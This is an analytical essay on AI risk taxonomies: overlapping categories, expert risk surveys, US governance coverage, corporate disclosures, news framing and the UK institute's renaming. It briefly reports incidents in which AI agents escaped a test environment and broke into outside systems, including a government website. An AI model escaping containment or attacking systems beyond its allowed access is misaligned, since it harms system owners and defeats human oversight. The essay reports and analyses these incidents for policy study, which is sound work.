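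The Reddit taxonomy has entries that MIT's lacks, including unfair treatment of delivery drivers by pay algorithms and the burden on staff whose managers adopt AI too early. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a changed or discontinued AI companion. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently.

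A taxonomy can cover a risk without giving it a heading. A coder could put the pay algorithms under MIT's subdomain for inequality and worse jobs, though readers might have trouble finding them there. Grief is harder to place, because MIT's subdomain on overreliance concerns people who depend too much on a system, whereas these users suffered because a company took the system away. Advice to rely less on chatbots might have prevented the attachment, but a company about to retire a model needs other measures, such as early notice and a way to save old conversations.

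Both studies also show that a comparison mostly reflects the interests of whoever builds the new list. Workplace scenarios produced categories for business losses, and Reddit posts produced a category for user frustration that applied to 45% of the posts. A secret weapons programme is unlikely to appear in either source.

### Which overlaps do damage

Overlapping categories cause double-counting when someone adds up their risks. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that one of its agents will break into an outside system next year, and lists that 2% under both "loss of control" and "cyber offence". If a director adds the two, the total risk appears to be 4%, although both entries describe the same event. Expert surveys that ask about overlapping risks can lead to similar errors.

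Incident counts can also be too high if editors split one event into several entries. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries with the same date that appear to describe this break-in, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The first attributes the harm to both "malfunction and misuse". Giving one entry two labels doesn't change the number of incidents counted, but a second entry for the same break-in adds one.

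Overlap can also leave it unclear who should act. The Medicare breach was both a cyberattack on a weak website and a failure to control an agent. Services Australia had to repair the website, and OpenAI had to work out why its agent had attacked it. An organisation that allowed one label per incident, with one department responsible for each label, might deal with only one of these problems. The danger is greater when different organisations are responsible for each problem. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age.

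Other overlaps are harmless. A researcher who searches MIT's repository for job losses may have to look under both inequality and the devaluation of human effort, which takes a few extra minutes. A developer that signs the EU's code has to assess both loss of control and cyber offence, so it doesn't need to decide which category an AI agent's break-in would belong to.

Overlap can be useful in a reporting rule. The Australian government's review recommended that officials consider requiring reports of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The Medicare breach would fit either description. A company could report such an incident at once, before working out what its agent had intended.

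## How the choice of categories directs attention

A legal reporting rule can make companies look for whatever it names. Most taxonomies aren't legally binding, so they may only record what people already worried about. To show that a list steers attention, one would need a case where the list changed, nothing else did, and people's work changed afterwards. Few cases come close. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and the EU code's drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. But in both cases, the people who changed the list had already decided that someone else should deal with the risk, so the changes mostly put earlier decisions into effect.

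Much of the other evidence comes from researchers at MIT, who have used the repository's 24 subdomains to question experts, label government documents and read company reports. Using one list makes the results easy to compare, but any flaw in the list affects all of them.

### What 272 experts feared most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

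For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

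| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

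The top two risks overlap, because an AI system's dangerous capabilities include ones people could use to build weapons or launch cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Two of the top five risks may therefore partly cover the same events. If every catastrophe counted under weapons and cyberattacks also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of a catastrophe in either category would be 21.5%. If none did, it could be as high as 42.5%. The study didn't collect estimates of combined risks. Merging the two categories would have made room for another risk in the top five.

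Experts who rated competition between developers faced a similar problem. They had to imagine what a race might lead to, perhaps a cyberattack they had already counted under another category.

Splitting a subject into two categories can lower its rank. When the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). Disinformation and influence (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) were separate categories. A single category covering both would probably have come first, unless about four in five of the experts who chose the loss of a shared sense of reality had also chosen disinformation and influence.

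AI welfare received low ratings because none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale, which included physical harm, financial loss and privacy, covered harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights instead, which they found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn that its low ratings don't mean experts think it unimportant. But they still count it when they report that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

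They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies, and give several reasons for caution:

- **The panel:** its members specialise in AI risk, and those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.
- **The threshold:** forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of them required 800 million deaths, not one million.
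- **The scale:** harms at the same level may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.
- **The scenarios:** experts may have imagined very different policies when they read "pragmatic mitigations".

The financial threshold is especially easy to misread. A reader who sees "a 21.5% chance of catastrophe" may picture mass death, while some of the experts may have been thinking of large financial losses. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

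The study shows that overlapping categories and missing types of harm can affect a ranking, but it doesn't show by how much, because every expert used the same list. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half of a panel a list with some categories merged or split.

### What American government documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET used the same subdomains to label laws, standards and other documents in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI governance. CSET reports that the researchers ran a pilot comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label more than 950 documents, and the total has since passed 1,000. Most of the documents are American.

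*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 684 documents that came from US federal authorities between January 2020 and January 2026, including proposals that never became law. The table compares them with the published classifications in MIT's repository.

| Subdomain | Share of published classifications | Share of federal documents |
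|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% |
| Privacy | 59% | 27% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 37% | 49% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 24% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 37% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 1% |
| AI welfare | 3% | 0% |

Discrimination is not near the top of the last column, where it should be if published classifications set the agenda for American lawmakers. The document writers' own concerns seem to matter more. About 61% of the federal documents mention national security, which may help explain why attacks on AI systems come first. AI welfare is at the bottom of both columns, but this is weak evidence that the classifications influenced officials, because classifiers and officials could each have ignored it for their own reasons.

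The federal documents' coverage also differs from the Delphi panel's priorities. The panel gave power centralization the third-highest chance of catastrophe among its top five risks, but only 21 documents mention it, and only one describes measures against it in detail. For every risk subdomain, fewer than half of the documents that mention it set out clear measures.

AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, so a gap in the documents isn't necessarily a gap in the law. For example, a bank that refuses loans because of race can break anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. One of Hung and colleagues' main findings is that finance gets little coverage relative to its vulnerability. The Delphi panel rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven domains.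 This finding is harder to interpret because banks already have many rules to follow, and AGORA mostly leaves out those that don't mention AI.

The machine labelling adds further uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model overrates how well documents cover risks when they contain language about governance. Its *AI Governance Map* adds that the model identifies "governance failure" too unreliably for that result to be usable. Hung and colleagues nevertheless report governance failure as the second most common risk, in 267 documents. They say a document should count only if it describes how governance might fail, but they don't report a separate check of those labels.

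The category of competitive dynamics might have a similar problem. It covers races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, but a bill urging the United States to stay ahead of China could use much the same words without treating the race as a danger.

The paper finds fraud in 160 documents, and cyberattacks and weapons in 112, but an appendix swaps the definitions of these two categories. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a printing error or whether the counts are swapped.

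Even an empty category can affect the results. To compare sectors, Hung and colleagues calculate how far the experts' vulnerability ratings exceed the coverage in federal documents. None of the documents covers AI welfare, so including it widens the gap for every sector. The Delphi researchers had also left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures. Hung and colleagues therefore also publish a version without this category.

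### What companies admit and newspapers report

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for the 24 risks in public documents from 200 large listed companies. The sample was the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

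Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks, compared with an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies in the top 100 most often mentioned discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). None mentioned power centralization or competitive dynamics, and only four mentioned dangerous capabilities.

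Across all the risks except AI welfare, there was no clear relationship between how often companies acknowledged a risk and how severe the Delphi panel thought it was (correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies were somewhat more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it, but not if experts considered them responsible for addressing it. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was a listed company.

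Part of the mismatch comes from two meanings of "risk". The experts were asked about harm to the world, while an annual report is mainly for investors, who want to know what could hurt the company. A bank has reason to list AI-assisted fraud because it can lose money to it, but a company that gains power through AI has little reason to list that gain as a risk.

The main exception, weapons and cyberattacks, ranked high with both companies and experts, possibly also because the category is broad. A retailer worried about AI-written malware and a laboratory worried about engineered viruses would both count as acknowledging the risk. The companies may have been thinking mostly of hackers, while the experts' estimate of a 21% chance of catastrophe also covers biological and nuclear weapons.

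The method could have made mentions of discrimination slightly easier to find. The researchers searched company websites for documents using words including "bias" and "ethic", but no words specific to concentrated power or races between developers. The choice of search words probably doesn't explain why the top companies never mentioned those two risks, because the researchers also read every company's annual report and searched each document for any mention of AI.

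Saeri and colleagues propose using the categories to change what companies report. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on its sector and its role in AI. They cite a study which found that after Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. This is better evidence that categories influence behavior than any survey of existing documents, because the change followed the requirement. But power centralization can't be measured in a standard unit, as emissions can in tonnes, so a company could fill in that part of a form without changing anything.

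Journalists' choices of which harms to cover are easier to compare across countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to find the harms described in English-language news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then sorted the harms into MIT's seven domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

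Within the United States, politics made a larger difference for some domains. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets, but the two sides were often making opposite complaints. Right-wing outlets objected that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. A rule that satisfied one side could anger the other. Because the category includes both kinds of complaint, a policymaker who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that the right cared more about racial discrimination.

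The sample has large gaps. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, and the right-wing group contained only about 460 articles. The study also measured what journalists covered, not whether any taxonomy influenced them. The reporters may never have heard of MIT's categories, which the researchers applied afterwards.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

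Researchers divide along similar lines over what to study. Work on "AI ethics" has focused on injustice and harms that people already suffer, while work on "AI safety" has focused on what more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers.

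Racial disparities, face recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions appeared almost only in ethics papers, while catastrophic risks, hidden backdoors in models and systems that improve themselves appeared almost only in safety papers. Both groups covered misuse, poor benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model does.

A language model then scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It labeled 95.4% of the papers "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without discussing the differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other side's approach. Such attacks appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

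The 95.4% figure is weaker evidence of a feud than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts a paper as disengaged if it has little to say about the other field. A paper on why image classifiers fail in fog has no obvious reason to discuss workers' rights. The scoring was also difficult. When the two researchers first scored a sample, their agreement (kappa) was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores.

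The fields overlap most directly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. About 30% of the papers that try to connect the fields discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the connecting papers covers robustness against attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers discuss. A company that assigned "ethics" and "safety" to separate teams could therefore miss problems that involve both, such as an attack that makes a hiring model discriminate.

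Some ethics researchers argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that deployed systems often lack, and that talk of future extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. The first argument is weaker now that agents have broken into outside systems, as in the Medicare breach. Counting papers can't settle the second, because two fields can ignore each other without taking readers or money from each other.

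Human rights provide another argument against putting catastrophe first. Allaham and colleagues mention Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after face-recognition software matched her to a carjacking suspect. Her right to liberty doesn't depend on how many other people the software misidentified. A scheme that starts at 50 casualties or a million deaths gives no weight to her case, or even to a thousand separate cases like it.

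The main argument for concentrating on catastrophe is that some harm can't be undone. A court can free and compensate someone after a wrongful arrest, and a legislature can restrict the software involved, but neither can reverse a pandemic that has killed millions. Courts and regulators also have long experience of discrimination and privacy cases, whereas few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A specialist body may do more good by working on risks that others can't assess.

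This argument supports giving some institutions a narrow job, but it doesn't justify leaving smaller harms off a general list. It also relies on probabilities that nobody can check. If an imagined catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh any number of wrongful arrests in a calculation of expected harm. The human-rights argument gives a reason why every victim matters, but it doesn't show how a government with a limited budget should choose between preventing wrongful arrests and preparing for a pandemic.

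### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government made a choice of this kind in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original plans, from November 2023, had included biased outputs among the societal harms it might test for. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

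Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mostly described the staff's existing work. But the announcement also added a team and ruled out a subject, so more than the name changed.

The institute continued some work that fits "safety" better than "security". It still studied loss of control, and it published research on how chatbots change people's political opinions. The word "security" therefore didn't exclude every topic outside its usual meaning, whereas the announcement had specifically excluded bias.

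The case is only moderate evidence that categories steer work. Ministers chose the new name and the new scope together, so nobody can separate their effects. Comparing the institute's staff, spending and publications on bias before and after February 2025 would be a better test than relying on the new name or the minister's assurance.
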